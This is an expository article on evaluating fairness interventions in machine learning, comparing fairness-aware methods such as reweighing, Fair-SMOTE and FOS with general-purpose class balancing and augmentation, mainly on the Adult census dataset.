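# Testing Fairness Methods Against Methods Designed Without Fairness in Mind

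## Fairness interventions and the methods they are tested against

Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether automated decisions are worse for some social groups than for others, and how developers can change systems that make such decisions. Most of their experiments use a binary classifier, a program that takes a description of a case (the features, written $x$) and returns one of two predictions, such as that a borrower will repay a loan or default. Developers train it on past cases for which they already know the true answer (the label, written $y$). Many classifiers first compute a score and predict the positive label when the score passes a threshold. The most common test case is the Adult dataset of 1994 US census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

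A sensitive attribute, written $a$, is a personal characteristic, such as sex, race or age, by which researchers assess fairness. People with the same value of $a$ form a group. Each combination of a group and a label, such as women with high income, is a cell. Some authors call a cell a "group", as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) do in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

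Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average error on the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula does not include the sensitive attribute, and a cell that holds one percent of the examples gets one percent of the weight in the average, so a model can fail on that cell with little effect on the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image classifier with ERM to recognize blond hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. It classified 94.8% of new photographs correctly, but only 41.1% in its worst cell. On the training photographs, its accuracy in the worst cell was 99.9%, so the network had fitted the rare cases but failed to generalize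 from them. General-purpose techniques such as data augmentation are designed to improve generalization, which is one reason to expect they could help a badly served group without any fairness objective.

### Before, during and after training

Fairness-aware methods fall into three types according to when they act. The fullest inventory is *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which collects 341 publications.

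Pre-processing methods change the training data. Reweighing weights each example by its group and label, so that positive cases from a disadvantaged group count for more. Massaging switches the labels of some examples close to the decision boundary, usually an equal number in each direction. Other methods delete examples or generate synthetic ones.

In-processing methods change the training procedure. Some add to the loss a penalty that grows with the difference between groups, or cap that difference. Adversarial methods train a second model to predict the sensitive attribute from the first model's output, and train the first model to make that prediction fail. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the method Sagawa and colleagues studied, replaces the average in the ERM formula with a maximum, so that training minimizes the loss of the cell where it is currently highest.

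Post-processing methods adjust a trained model's predictions without changing the model. The best-known procedure, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), sets a different score threshold for each group.

In-processing is the most common approach in the inventory, with 212 publications, compared with 123 for pre-processing and 56 for post-processing; 70 publications combine several techniques. Large language models have since added another approach, in which the user tries to influence fairness through the prompt's wording and choice of worked examples. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) reports that older machine-learning methods still consistently do better on tabular data.

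### Measuring a gap

Whether a general-purpose method does as well as a fairness-aware one depends on the measure. The invented counts below describe one classifier's predictions for two groups of 100 people.

| True label and prediction | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, predicted positive (true positive, TP) | 40 | 12 |
| Positive, predicted negative (false negative, FN) | 10 | 8 |
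| Negative, predicted positive (false positive, FP) | 10 | 8 |
| Negative, predicted negative (true negative, TN) | 40 | 72 |

Demographic parity requires that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=A) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=B)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. Group A's rate is 50% and group B's is 20%, a gap of 30 points. Hardt and colleagues objected that this criterion can rule out a perfect classifier. In the table, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B truly have the positive label, so a classifier that made no errors would leave the same 30-point gap.

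They proposed two criteria that take the true label into account. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, where

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier recognizes. The rates are 40/50, or 80%, and 12/20, or 60%, which makes a gap of 20 points. Equalized odds requires, in addition, equal false positive rates:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

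The two gaps are 20 and 10 percentage points, and papers combine them into one number in different ways. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) adds the absolute differences, which gives 30 points here. According to *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023), some methods average them instead, which would give 15. The formula in the survey by Hort and colleagues adds signed differences, so a disadvantage in one rate can cancel an advantage in the other. A reader can therefore compare equalized-odds figures from different papers only after checking the formula behind each.

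The accuracy gap compares the share of correct predictions, $(TP+TN)/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the size of the group. Group A scores 80% and group B 84%. This gap of 4 points favours group B, which does worse on true positive rate. Eighty of its 100 members have the negative label, and the classifier is good at recognizing those. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the accuracies:

$$\min_{g} \; P(\hat{y}=y \mid g)$$

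If $g$ ranges over the two groups, the answer is 80%. If it ranges over the four cells, the answer is 60%, the accuracy for truly positive people in group B.

One set of predictions thus produced gaps of 30, 20 and 4 points, the last in the opposite direction. Hort and colleagues counted 109 fairness metrics in the literature and found that 45% of publications reported only one. The gap in positive predictions appeared in 136 publications, equal opportunity in 91 and the accuracy gap in 29. A general-purpose method may match a fairness-aware one on the reported metric but do worse on another. Accuracy should also be reported alongside the gaps, because a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction, satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly.

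### What researchers compare with

Anyone who proposes an intervention has to decide what to run beside it. Hort and colleagues recorded those decisions. Of their 341 publications, 324 contain experiments, and 308 of these compare the new method with something. The comparisons overlap, since one publication may use several:

- 254 include the original model, without the intervention;
- 30 include a model whose developers removed the sensitive attribute from the features;
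- 13 include a random baseline;
- 4 include a constant classifier;
- 51 include a fairness-unaware method, such as general data augmentation set against fairness-aware resampling.

Fifty-one publications, about one in six, compared a fairness method with a technique from outside the fairness literature. Of these, 23 tested pre-processing methods, 27 in-processing methods and 6 post-processing methods, with five publications counted under two types. The 51 exclude publications that compared only with ERM. ERM is also fairness-unaware, but the survey classifies it as the original model.

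Comparing an intervention with the original model shows whether it changed anything, and Hort and colleagues treat this comparison as the minimum requirement. Removing the sensitive attribute is a weak baseline because the remaining features often reveal it. Hardt and colleagues call such features redundant encodings. Comparing the intervention with other fairness-aware methods shows how it ranks among them, but 50 of the 114 publications that tested a pre-processing method did not do this. None of these comparisons separates the effect of the fairness objective from the effects of the method's other changes.

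The surveyors ran their last search in July 2022 and left out methods that work only on images or text, so the counts describe practice outside those areas up to the early 2020s. Habits seem to have changed slowly since then. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) observed in *BiMi Sheets* that researchers often benchmark new methods against a small established set, mostly from 2016 to 2019. Some recent work on images does test general-purpose methods directly. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) includes RandAugment, a standard method for altering training images that was not designed to reduce bias, and reports that it improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets.

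### The general-purpose method as a control

A fairness-aware augmentation method might generate extra training examples for the smallest cells. Compared with ERM, this enlarges the training set, adds variety that may reduce overfitting, and probably shifts the balance between the two class labels. Its developers may also have spent longer tuning it than tuning the baseline. The fairness component is only that the method favours particular groups, so if the gap narrows, any of the other differences could be responsible.

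Generic augmentation can serve as a control for fairness-aware augmentation if it adds the same number of examples and receives the same amount of tuning, because the two methods then differ in almost nothing except whether they take group into account. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a guide to experimental method, Krishnamachari (2026) notes that a proposed method is usually a bundle of components, and that the headline result compares the whole bundle with a baseline. The usual remedy is an ablation study, in which researchers remove or replace one component at a time and measure what happens. Krishnamachari rates replacing the component with a simpler, off-the-shelf counterpart as the most rigorous variant where possible. Generic augmentation is such a counterpart to fairness-aware augmentation.

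Machine learning researchers have credited the wrong component before. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes how Melis and colleagues re-examined a series of published improvements credited to new network architectures and found that the gains came from better tuning. With equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

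Some general-purpose methods are not controls in this sense. If a pretrained network beats a post-processing method, the result can help a practitioner choose which to deploy, but the two differ in too many respects to show which component of either one mattered. Comparing more similar methods gives better evidence about what caused the difference in results.

Suppose, for illustration, that the gap in true positive rates is 10 points under ERM, 7 under generic augmentation and 6 under fairness-aware augmentation. An author who compared fairness-aware augmentation only with ERM would report a 4-point improvement and credit the fairness objective. But generic augmentation achieves 3 of those points without that objective. If the runs match in other respects and the differences exceed the variation between repeated runs, a reader may infer that the 4-point improvement is not by itself evidence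 for the fairness component, and that switching from generic to fairness-aware augmentation narrows the gap by one more point on this dataset and measure.

It is tempting to go on and say that augmentation accounts for three quarters of the improvement and the fairness component for one quarter. That subtraction assumes that the effects add up, so that the fairness component is worth one point whether or not augmentation accompanies it. The experiment has only three conditions, and the claim needs a fourth: the fairness component without augmentation. An approximation would be to weight the original examples by cell and add none. Write $G$ for the gap in each condition. The departure from additivity is

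$$G_{\text{both}} - G_{\text{augmentation}} - G_{\text{fairness}} + G_{\text{neither}} = 6 - 7 - G_{\text{fairness}} + 10 = 9 - G_{\text{fairness}}$$

The three observed numbers are compatible with a missing gap of 9, 6 or 10 points. If it were 9, the effects would add up exactly. If it were 6, the fairness component could have produced the whole improvement alone, and augmentation would be a partial substitute for it. If it were 10, the fairness component would have an effect only in combination with augmentation.

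Components can interact strongly. Sagawa and colleagues ran all four conditions on the celebrity photographs, with group DRO as the fairness-aware component and a strong penalty on large network weights as the general-purpose one. Accuracy in the worst cell was 41.1% under both ERM and group DRO. Adding the penalty lowered ERM's accuracy to 37.8% but raised group DRO's to 86.7%, more than 45 points above ERM alone. Their explanation is that a large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, which brings the loss close to zero in every cell and leaves group DRO no worst cell to improve. The penalty prevents the perfect fit. An experimenter who tested one change at a time would have discarded both, which is why Krishnamachari recommends factorial designs, which test combinations as well as single changes.

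When a statistical test finds no significant difference between an intervention and its control, the two may perform equally well, or the experiment may be too small to detect a difference. Krishnamachari advises researchers to set in advance the largest difference they would still count as equivalent, and to claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. In the invented example, where the observed difference is one point, suppose the margin is 2 points. An interval from 0.2 to 1.8 points would support the claim that generic augmentation does as well as the intervention, while an interval from −2 to 4 points would leave the question open.

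Two methods may work differently even when there is strong evidence that they perform equally well. One may raise the true positive rate of the worse-served group while the other lowers that of the better-served group, leaving similar gaps between the groups. Lipton and Steinhardt argue that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and they also recommend robustness checks and close examination of individual errors.

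### Simple methods that use group labels

Authors who challenge an elaborate fairness method often call their alternative "simple", but a simple method is not necessarily fairness-unaware. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested four ways to balance training data. Two discard examples until all classes, or all cells, are equally large. The other two keep every example but draw those from smaller classes or cells more often. All four are simple in that they have no more settings to tune than ERM, but the two that balance cells require the sensitive attribute of every training example.

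Cell balancing and group DRO both use group labels. If cell balancing matches group DRO, the simpler way of using those labels is as effective as the more complicated one, but the result doesn't show whether training needed them. Only a tie between group DRO and a method that ignores groups, such as class balancing, would suggest that it didn't.

Conversely, some methods aim for fairness without using group labels. Just Train Twice, which appears in the same experiments, briefly trains a model with ERM, then trains a second model on data in which the examples the first got wrong are repeated many times. It never uses the sensitive attribute in training, but its purpose is to raise worst-group accuracy. *AIM-Fair* (2025) compares its method with six debiasing methods of this kind. None of them can serve as a control without a fairness component, because each has one that works without group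 labels.

A method can use group labels at three points, not counting the test data, where every researcher needs them to compute a gap between groups.

A method can use group labels in training, as reweighing, cell balancing and group DRO do, or in model selection. Choosing the settings or the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data requires group labels, even if the model is plain ERM. Idrissi and colleagues selected all their models this way.

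The third is prediction, where the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues require each new person's sensitive attribute. Many designers avoid this, partly because anti-discrimination law may forbid decisions based openly on a protected characteristic. They use the attribute in training to produce a classifier that does not take it as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, proved that group-specific thresholds give the highest possible accuracy for given rates of positive predictions in each group. A classifier without access to the attribute can at best match that accuracy.

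They also simulated a hiring process in which past decisions had depended only on work experience. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women had 5. A method that used sex only during training brought men's and women's hiring rates close together by relying on hair length, which was irrelevant to the job. It rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained classifier would have hired, and it helped some long-haired men.

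Any comparison therefore has to account for which methods have access to group labels. Group-specific thresholds use these labels at prediction time, so a fairness-unaware method that performs equally well without them does so with less information. If it performs worse, the missing labels may be the reason, in which case the result is weak evidence that a fairness objective in training would have helped.

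## Class balancing versus group balancing in tabular data

In a dataset such as Adult, one class label is much rarer than the other, and most people with the rare label come from one group. Class balancing makes the two labels equally common without using group membership. Several fairness-aware methods also balance the labels within each group, so class balancing is the obvious control for them.

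### How each method changes the training data

Random oversampling makes the classes equal in size by repeating randomly chosen examples of the rarer class, while random undersampling does so by deleting randomly chosen examples of the more common class. Repeating examples can lead a model to memorize particular people, and deleting them discards information.

Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, proposed creating new examples. Their synthetic minority over-sampling technique takes an example $x_i$ of the rarer class, finds its nearest neighbours within that class (usually five), picks one of them, $x_j$, at random, and places a new example on the line between the two:

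$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If one person with a high income is 30 and works 40 hours a week, and another is 40 and works 50, then $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a new example of a 35-year-old who works 45 hours and also has a high income. A variant called SMOTE-NC handles categories such as occupation. On mammography data, Chawla and colleagues found that heavy repetition produced much larger decision trees than SMOTE did, and that those trees recognized the rare class less well.

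*Bias in Machine Learning Software* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies, 2021) adapted the idea to fairness. Its method, Fair-SMOTE, enlarges every cell to the size of the largest. To make a new example, it picks a random parent $p$ from a cell and finds its two nearest neighbours there, $c_1$ and $c_2$. For numeric columns, *Fair-SSL* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Tu, 2022) gives the rule $p + f(c_1 - c_2)$ with $f = 0.8$. The algorithm applies this rule to each column with probability 0.8 and otherwise copies the parent's value. For a text category, the original version picks at random from the values of the parent and its two neighbours.

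Fair-SMOTE then deletes training examples whose labels it treats as suspect. To find them, it trains a logistic regression, a simple model that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of features, and switches the sensitive attribute of every training example. If the model's prediction changes, the algorithm drops the example. On Adult, 11% of the original rows failed this test when the sensitive attribute was sex.

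Fair Oversampling (FOS), which Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022) introduced in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning*, stays closer to SMOTE. It enlarges the rarer class separately within each group until the two classes are equal there, so the groups may still differ in size. For the group that needs fewer new examples, FOS interpolates only between members of the same cell. For the other group, the paper's text says that neighbours are drawn from the whole rarer class, so a new example can lie between a man and a woman, but the pseudocode keeps them within the cell. Probably because of a misprint, the pseudocode also reverses the subtraction in SMOTE's formula, which would place the new example on the far side of $x_i$ from its neighbour.

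Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, creates no examples. It gives each one a weight that depends on its cell:

$$w(a,y) = \frac{N_a \, N_y}{N \, N_{a,y}}$$

$N_a$ is the number of people in group $a$, $N_y$ the number in class $y$, $N_{a,y}$ the number in both, and $N$ the number in the dataset. If group and label were unrelated, $N_a N_y / N$ people would be in both. The weight is that number divided by the actual number, $N_{a,y}$. During training, the learner multiplies each example's loss by its weight.

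### What balancing does to the Adult data

According to Chakraborty and colleagues, 24% of the people in the Adult dataset have high incomes. Men make up 86% of these high earners and 60% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, about 206 men and 34 women have high incomes, and 456 men and 304 women do not. The share with a high income is 31.2% among men and 10.0% among women, a difference of 21 percentage points. The odds of having a high income (high earners divided by everyone else) are 0.453 for men and 0.111 for women, which gives an odds ratio of 4.1.

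To balance the classes, oversampling increases the number of high earners from 240 to 760, a factor of 3.17. Because the method doesn't take sex into account, it multiplies both groups' odds of being high earners by about that factor, to 1.43 for men and 0.35 for women. The odds ratio stays at 4.1, but the share of high earners rises to 58.9% among men and 25.9% among women, and the difference grows to 33 points. The same odds ratio produces a larger difference in percentages when the positive label is common than when it is rare. Women's share of the data falls from 34% to 27% because most of the added high earners are men. Undersampling the low earners leads to the same percentages.

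The table compares this with the methods that use group labels. The SMOTE row is based on the assumption that the new examples have the same ratio of men to women as the originals.

| Training data | High income, men | High income, women | Difference | Women's share of the data | Examples added per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.2% | 10.0% | 21 points | 34% | 0 |
| Random oversampling or SMOTE | 58.9% | 25.9% | 33 points | 27% | 520 |
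| Reweighing | 24% | 24% | 0 | 34% | 0 |
| FOS | 50% | 50% | 0 | 40% | 520 |
| Fair-SMOTE, before deletions | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 824 |

Reweighing gives women with high incomes a weight of 2.41 and men with high incomes 0.77. This removes the relation between sex and income but leaves high incomes as rare as before. Fair-SMOTE makes all four combinations of sex and income equally common, which removes the differences between men and women in both positive rate and group size. Dablain and colleagues report slightly different counts, which give an odds ratio of 3.6. With those counts, class balancing widens the difference in positive rates from 19.5 to 30.1 percentage points.

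These figures describe training labels, and a model's predictions may not match them exactly. With enough data and a flexible enough model, class balancing multiplies everyone's estimated odds of a high income by 3.17. A person with a true probability of 24% receives an estimate of 50%, so balancing the classes amounts to lowering the decision threshold from 50% to 24%. The lower threshold can widen or narrow a gap between groups, depending on whose scores lie between 24% and 50%.

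The example also shows why class balancing can damage calibration, the agreement between estimated probabilities and observed frequencies. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent studies of resampling found such damage. These studies also found that SMOTE's variants help less when researchers use a strong learner and tune the threshold. From a random sample of 300 applications, the paper estimates that 37% resample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data. This can leak information about the test examples into training, and it inflates the reported performance.

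### Class balancing alone

Chakraborty and colleagues tested four class-balancing methods on Adult with logistic regression. K-means SMOTE clusters similar examples before interpolating. In the table, recall is the overall true positive rate. The average odds difference is the mean of the between-group differences in true and false positive rates. Disparate impact is how far the ratio of the groups' positive-prediction rates is from 1. Lower values are better in the last four columns.

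| Method | Recall | Accuracy | Average odds difference | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Random undersampling | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Random oversampling | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| SMOTE | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| K-means SMOTE | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

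They concluded that all four methods damage fairness. Three of the four measures got worse with every method, but the fourth, the average odds difference, improved from 0.12 to 0.08 or 0.09 with every method except SMOTE.

That fall is hard to reconcile with the other columns. After undersampling, the true positive rates differ by 36 points but the average odds difference is only 9 points, so the false positive rates must differ in the opposite direction by at least 18 points. Since 31% of men and 10% of women have high incomes, such a classifier would favour men in positive predictions by less than 10 points, but the table gives 37. Rounding and the use of medians over repeated runs are unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the average odds column is probably less reliable than the others.

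SMOTE's effect also depended on the type of learner. Chakraborty and colleagues write that SMOTE consistently increases bias, but it did not do so on Adult for sex with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The equal opportunity and demographic parity gaps both went from 0.17 to 0.16. With a support vector machine, which looks for the widest margin between the classes, the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.24 to 0.52. SMOTE changed the forest's decisions much less than those of logistic regression, so it had little opportunity to alter the forest's gaps in either direction: recall rose from 0.51 to 0.61 and the false positive rate from 0.06 to 0.07 for the forest, while for logistic regression recall rose from 0.42 to 0.70 and the false positive rate from 0.07 to 0.25.

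Fair-SMOTE reduced the equal opportunity gap on Adult to 0.02 with logistic regression and 0.04 with a random forest. With the forest, accuracy was lower under Fair-SMOTE (0.78) than under SMOTE (0.83). The comparison is also loose, because Fair-SMOTE adds more examples than SMOTE, uses a different rule to generate them and deletes some afterwards.

There is better evidence that Fair-SMOTE's high recall comes from balancing the classes, at least on the Adult dataset. Chakraborty and colleagues compared it with two other fairness-aware methods: Optimized Pre-processing, which transforms the training data, and Fairway, their own earlier method, which tunes a learner's settings. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, all three had equal opportunity gaps of 0.02 or 0.03. Fair-SMOTE's recall was 0.71, against 0.41 and 0.25 for the others, and the researchers present this combination of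 fairness and performance as their main achievement. But plain SMOTE, with the same learner, reached a recall of 0.70. The other two methods did not include class balancing, which is a general-purpose technique, and Fair-SMOTE needed group labels only to narrow the gap.

### The same number of synthetic examples, divided differently

FOS permits a stricter test because it adds as many high earners to Adult as SMOTE does when balancing the classes, 25,468 in the full dataset. About 21,600 of SMOTE's additions would be men and 3,900 would be women, while FOS adds 12,814 men and 12,654 women. The training sets have the same size and overall label balance, but the methods differ in this split between men and women and in how FOS chooses some neighbours.

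Dablain and colleagues ran both with logistic regression. The table gives their results for Adult in percentages and percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 67.7 | 31.9 | 7.3 |
| SMOTE | 76.0 | 27.0 | 37.8 |
| Reweighing | 69.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
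| FOS | 73.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

SMOTE slightly narrowed the gap in true positive rates but opened a large gap in false positive rates. A lower threshold turns many low earners into false positives, and presumably more men than women had scores just below the old threshold. SMOTE would therefore look slightly fairer under equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates, but much less fair under equalized odds, which also compares false positive rates. FOS nearly closed both gaps, but its balanced accuracy was about 2.5 points lower than SMOTE's.

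Such comparisons often lack a condition with a fairness component but no augmentation, and reweighing comes close to providing one. The average of the two gaps was 19.6 points with neither component, 32.4 with SMOTE, 1.1 with reweighing and 1.6 with FOS. On Adult, generic oversampling made the average worse, while reweighing, which uses group labels but creates no examples, did as well as FOS. The advantage of FOS over reweighing is its higher balanced accuracy, which, like Fair-SMOTE's recall, results from balancing the classes.

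The other two datasets gave different results. On COMPAS, which records whether defendants were later charged with another offence, SMOTE slightly widened the average gap, from 21.3 to 22.7 points, while FOS reduced it to 2.8. The larger class is only 1.22 times the size of the smaller, so SMOTE had few examples to add. On the German credit data, SMOTE narrowed the average gap from 10.8 to 8.7 points with logistic regression and from 10.5 to 5.3 with a support vector machine, while FOS narrowed it to 5.6 and 3.1. SMOTE therefore achieved about 40% of FOS's improvement with the first model and 70% with the second. But the German data cover only 1,000 people, including 109 women with bad credit. With five-fold cross-validation, each test fold holds about 22 of these women, so one more correct prediction raises the fold's accuracy for this group by more than four points.

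### Adding synthetic data without changing the balance

Generic augmentation need not balance classes or groups. In *Data Augmentation via Diffusion Model to Enhance AI Fairness*, Blow, Qian and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records, to generate 20,000, 100,000 or 150,000 synthetic records resembling those in the Adult dataset. They added these to 28,048 real training examples, trained five kinds of model and measured gaps by sex and by race, with and without reweighing. The figures below are average odds differences by sex, in points and regardless of direction.

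| Synthetic examples added | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, reweighed | Random forest | Random forest, reweighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8 | 1.9 | 32.9 | 6.4 |
| 20,000 | 33.4 | 2.4 | 33.8 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 34.6 | 2.0 | 34.5 | 2.6 |
| 150,000 | 34.9 | 2.5 | 33.8 | 2.9 |

Reweighing produced nearly all of the fairness improvement in these results, although the abstract attributes it to the synthetic data. Synthetic data alone slightly widened the gap by sex for both models, and logistic regression reached its lowest gap without any. Adding synthetic data after reweighing did narrow the random forest's gap by a few points. The results for race were less uniform. Without reweighing, 20,000 synthetic examples narrowed the random forest's gap from 13.4 to 8.0 points, but with 150,000 the gap was 13.8.

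This fits the arithmetic of the Adult example. The synthetic people had nearly the same distribution of sex, race and occupation as the real ones. If they also reproduced the relation between those features and income, adding them enlarged the dataset without changing the odds of a high income for men or women.

The results for the other models should be read with caution. After reweighing, the decision tree had a balanced accuracy of exactly 100% in every condition, which is implausible on Adult and suggests an error in the evaluation. The tree's row for sex with 20,000 synthetic examples and no reweighing is identical to its row for race, so the apparent drop in the gap for sex in that condition is probably a copying mistake. The results for a nearest-neighbour classifier changed little or not at all after reweighing, presumably because the standard version ignores example weights.

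### Why balancing cells can narrow a gap

*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) provides a theory of these effects for equal opportunity. The theory covers two groups, A and B, where the imbalance puts B at a disadvantage. The classifier uses the features $x$ but not the group. It estimates the log-odds of the positive label, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a positive label to that of a negative one, and predicts positive when this estimate is at least zero.

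One source of disadvantage is prevalence imbalance, where the positive label is rarer in group B than in the other group. To remove it, a developer can add positive examples from B until both groups have the same odds of a positive label. This multiplies the number of positive examples from B by the odds ratio (the other group's odds divided by B's).

Now take all the people with a particular set of features $x$. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the amounts of positive examples from each group at that point, and $n$ the amount of negative examples. The log-odds change from $\log\frac{p_A + p_B}{n}$ to $\log\frac{p_A + \mathrm{OR}\cdot p_B}{n}$. Write $\omega_B(x) = p_B/(p_A+p_B)$ for group B's share of the positives at $x$. The difference between the two expressions is

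$$\log\big(1 + (\mathrm{OR}-1)\,\omega_B(x)\big)$$

The negatives cancel, and the shift in log-odds is never below zero. On Adult, where OR is 4.1, the shift is zero for combinations of features where all the high earners are men. It is 0.94 where half of them are women, equivalent to lowering the threshold from 50% to 28%, and 1.41 where all of them are women, equivalent to a threshold of 20%. Class balancing instead shifts the log-odds by 1.15 everywhere. Cell balancing can favour women without showing the classifier anyone's sex, because it gives the largest shift to combinations of features typical of female high earners. It also favours men who share those features, as the hair-length rule did in the hiring simulation by Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley.

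Because the shift only adds positive predictions, no one in either group loses one. The gap in true positive rates narrows if the newly recognized positives come disproportionately from group B. Ma and colleagues prove that this happens under three main conditions:

- In the band of scores just below the old threshold, group B's share of the positives exceeds its overall share by at least some amount $\kappa$. For Adult, women would have to make up more than 14% of the high earners at points where the estimated probability lies between about 20% and 50%.
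- Enough positives have scores close to the threshold. A constant $c_\Psi$ measures their density.
- The correction does not overshoot, so group A's true positive rate is still at least as high as group B's afterwards.

Let $q$ be group B's overall share of the positives. Within the band, the log-odds shift is then at least $s = \log\big(1+(\mathrm{OR}-1)(q+\kappa)\big)$, and the gap shrinks by at least $K s$, where

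$$K = \frac{\kappa\,c_\Psi}{q\,(1-q)}$$

Improvement under these conditions comes from raising group B's true positive rate more than group A's, so it is not levelling down. False positives can rise in both groups, and the theorem does not limit them.

The other source of disadvantage is group-size imbalance. Group B is small, so the model mostly fits group A. Adding people from B in their existing proportions of positives and negatives raises the log-odds where a member of B is more likely to be positive than a member of A with the same features, and lowers them elsewhere. If the positive label is also rarer in B, there may be few points where the log-odds rise, and adding members of B without regard to their labels could reduce their chances of a positive prediction.

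Full balancing, which equalizes all four cells as Fair-SMOTE does, combines three steps: equal prevalence, equal group sizes and equal classes. The theorem for full balancing assumes that the positive label is rarer in B than in A and no more common than the negative label in A, and that A is still the larger group once prevalence is equal. Adult meets these requirements: high earners are 31% of men and 10% of women, and men would still make up 60% of the data. The conditions about scores near the threshold must hold as well, and nobody can check those from the cell counts. When they do hold, the guaranteed improvement is

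$$K\left[s + c'\Big(\alpha_1-\tfrac12\Big) + \log\frac{1}{\rho_A}\right] - C\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

The three terms in brackets correspond to the three steps. Here $\alpha_1$ is group A's share once prevalence is equal, $c'$ measures how strongly a larger share for group B raises the log-odds near the threshold, and $\rho_A$ is group A's original odds. The last term accounts for imperfect synthetic data.

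The class-balancing term, $\log(1/\rho_A)$, is positive, which is compatible with the finding that class balancing damages fairness. Under the theorem's conditions, uniformly lowering the threshold also helps group B, because B's positives are concentrated just below the old threshold. Where group A's positives dominate that band, lowering the threshold widens the gap. This may be why SMOTE narrowed the gap in true positive rates in one logistic regression experiment on Adult and widened it in another, although Chakraborty et al. and Dablain et al. also prepared the data differently. The widening from 21 to 33 points in the training labels doesn't by itself show that class balancing damages fairness.

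### Generator error and the limits of exact balance

Everything up to the last term assumes that new examples come from the true distribution of their cell. With unlimited data, adding such examples would be equivalent to reweighting the cells. Real generators make errors, which Ma and colleagues measure for each cell as the largest difference between the true and synthetic probabilities of any event. The overall error $\epsilon$ weights each cell's error by how many synthetic examples the cell needs. On Adult, the weight is 0.23 for women with high incomes, 0.14 for men with high incomes and 0.08 for women with low incomes. The smallest cell has the largest weight, even though it gives a generator the least data to learn from. Generating more examples cannot make up for the shortage of real data, because examples generated from the same few people add no independent information about the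 population.

The theory's treatment of generator error does not cover SMOTE. SMOTE generates all its examples on a finite number of line segments, which take up no volume in a space of continuous features, so its error by the theory's measure need not be small. The experiments with SMOTE show how well it works in practice but do not confirm that the theorem applies to it.

Even with a perfect generator, balancing may leave a gap between groups because it equalizes the sizes of the cells but not the features of the people in them. If highly paid women differ from highly paid men in their occupations and hours, a single rule for both groups can still recognize a smaller share of the women. Balancing may also reduce accuracy on the real population, where the cells are unequal in size. Extra examples may not help in a cell that is already easy to classify.

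*Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024) presents evidence that partial balancing can work better than full balancing. The researchers tested five generators on four datasets and measured gaps by sex. One strategy left the larger group unchanged and added examples to the other only until both had the same ratio of positives to negatives, which Ma and colleagues call prevalence balancing. This strategy gave better fairness results than equalizing all four cells, and the classifier still ranked positives above negatives well. Panagiotou and colleagues attribute the better results to adding less synthetic data. With the Adult shares used above, matching the ratio takes 104 new examples per 1,000 people, while full balance takes 824. Overall accuracy tended to fall with any kind of synthetic data, and SMOTE-NC did about as well as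 two neural-network generators.

Balancing the cells can also fail. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) applied SMOTE-NC to the cells of a student dropout dataset and concluded that oversampling alone did not overcome the unfairness. Oversampling also did not restore the information lost by merging several outcomes into two.

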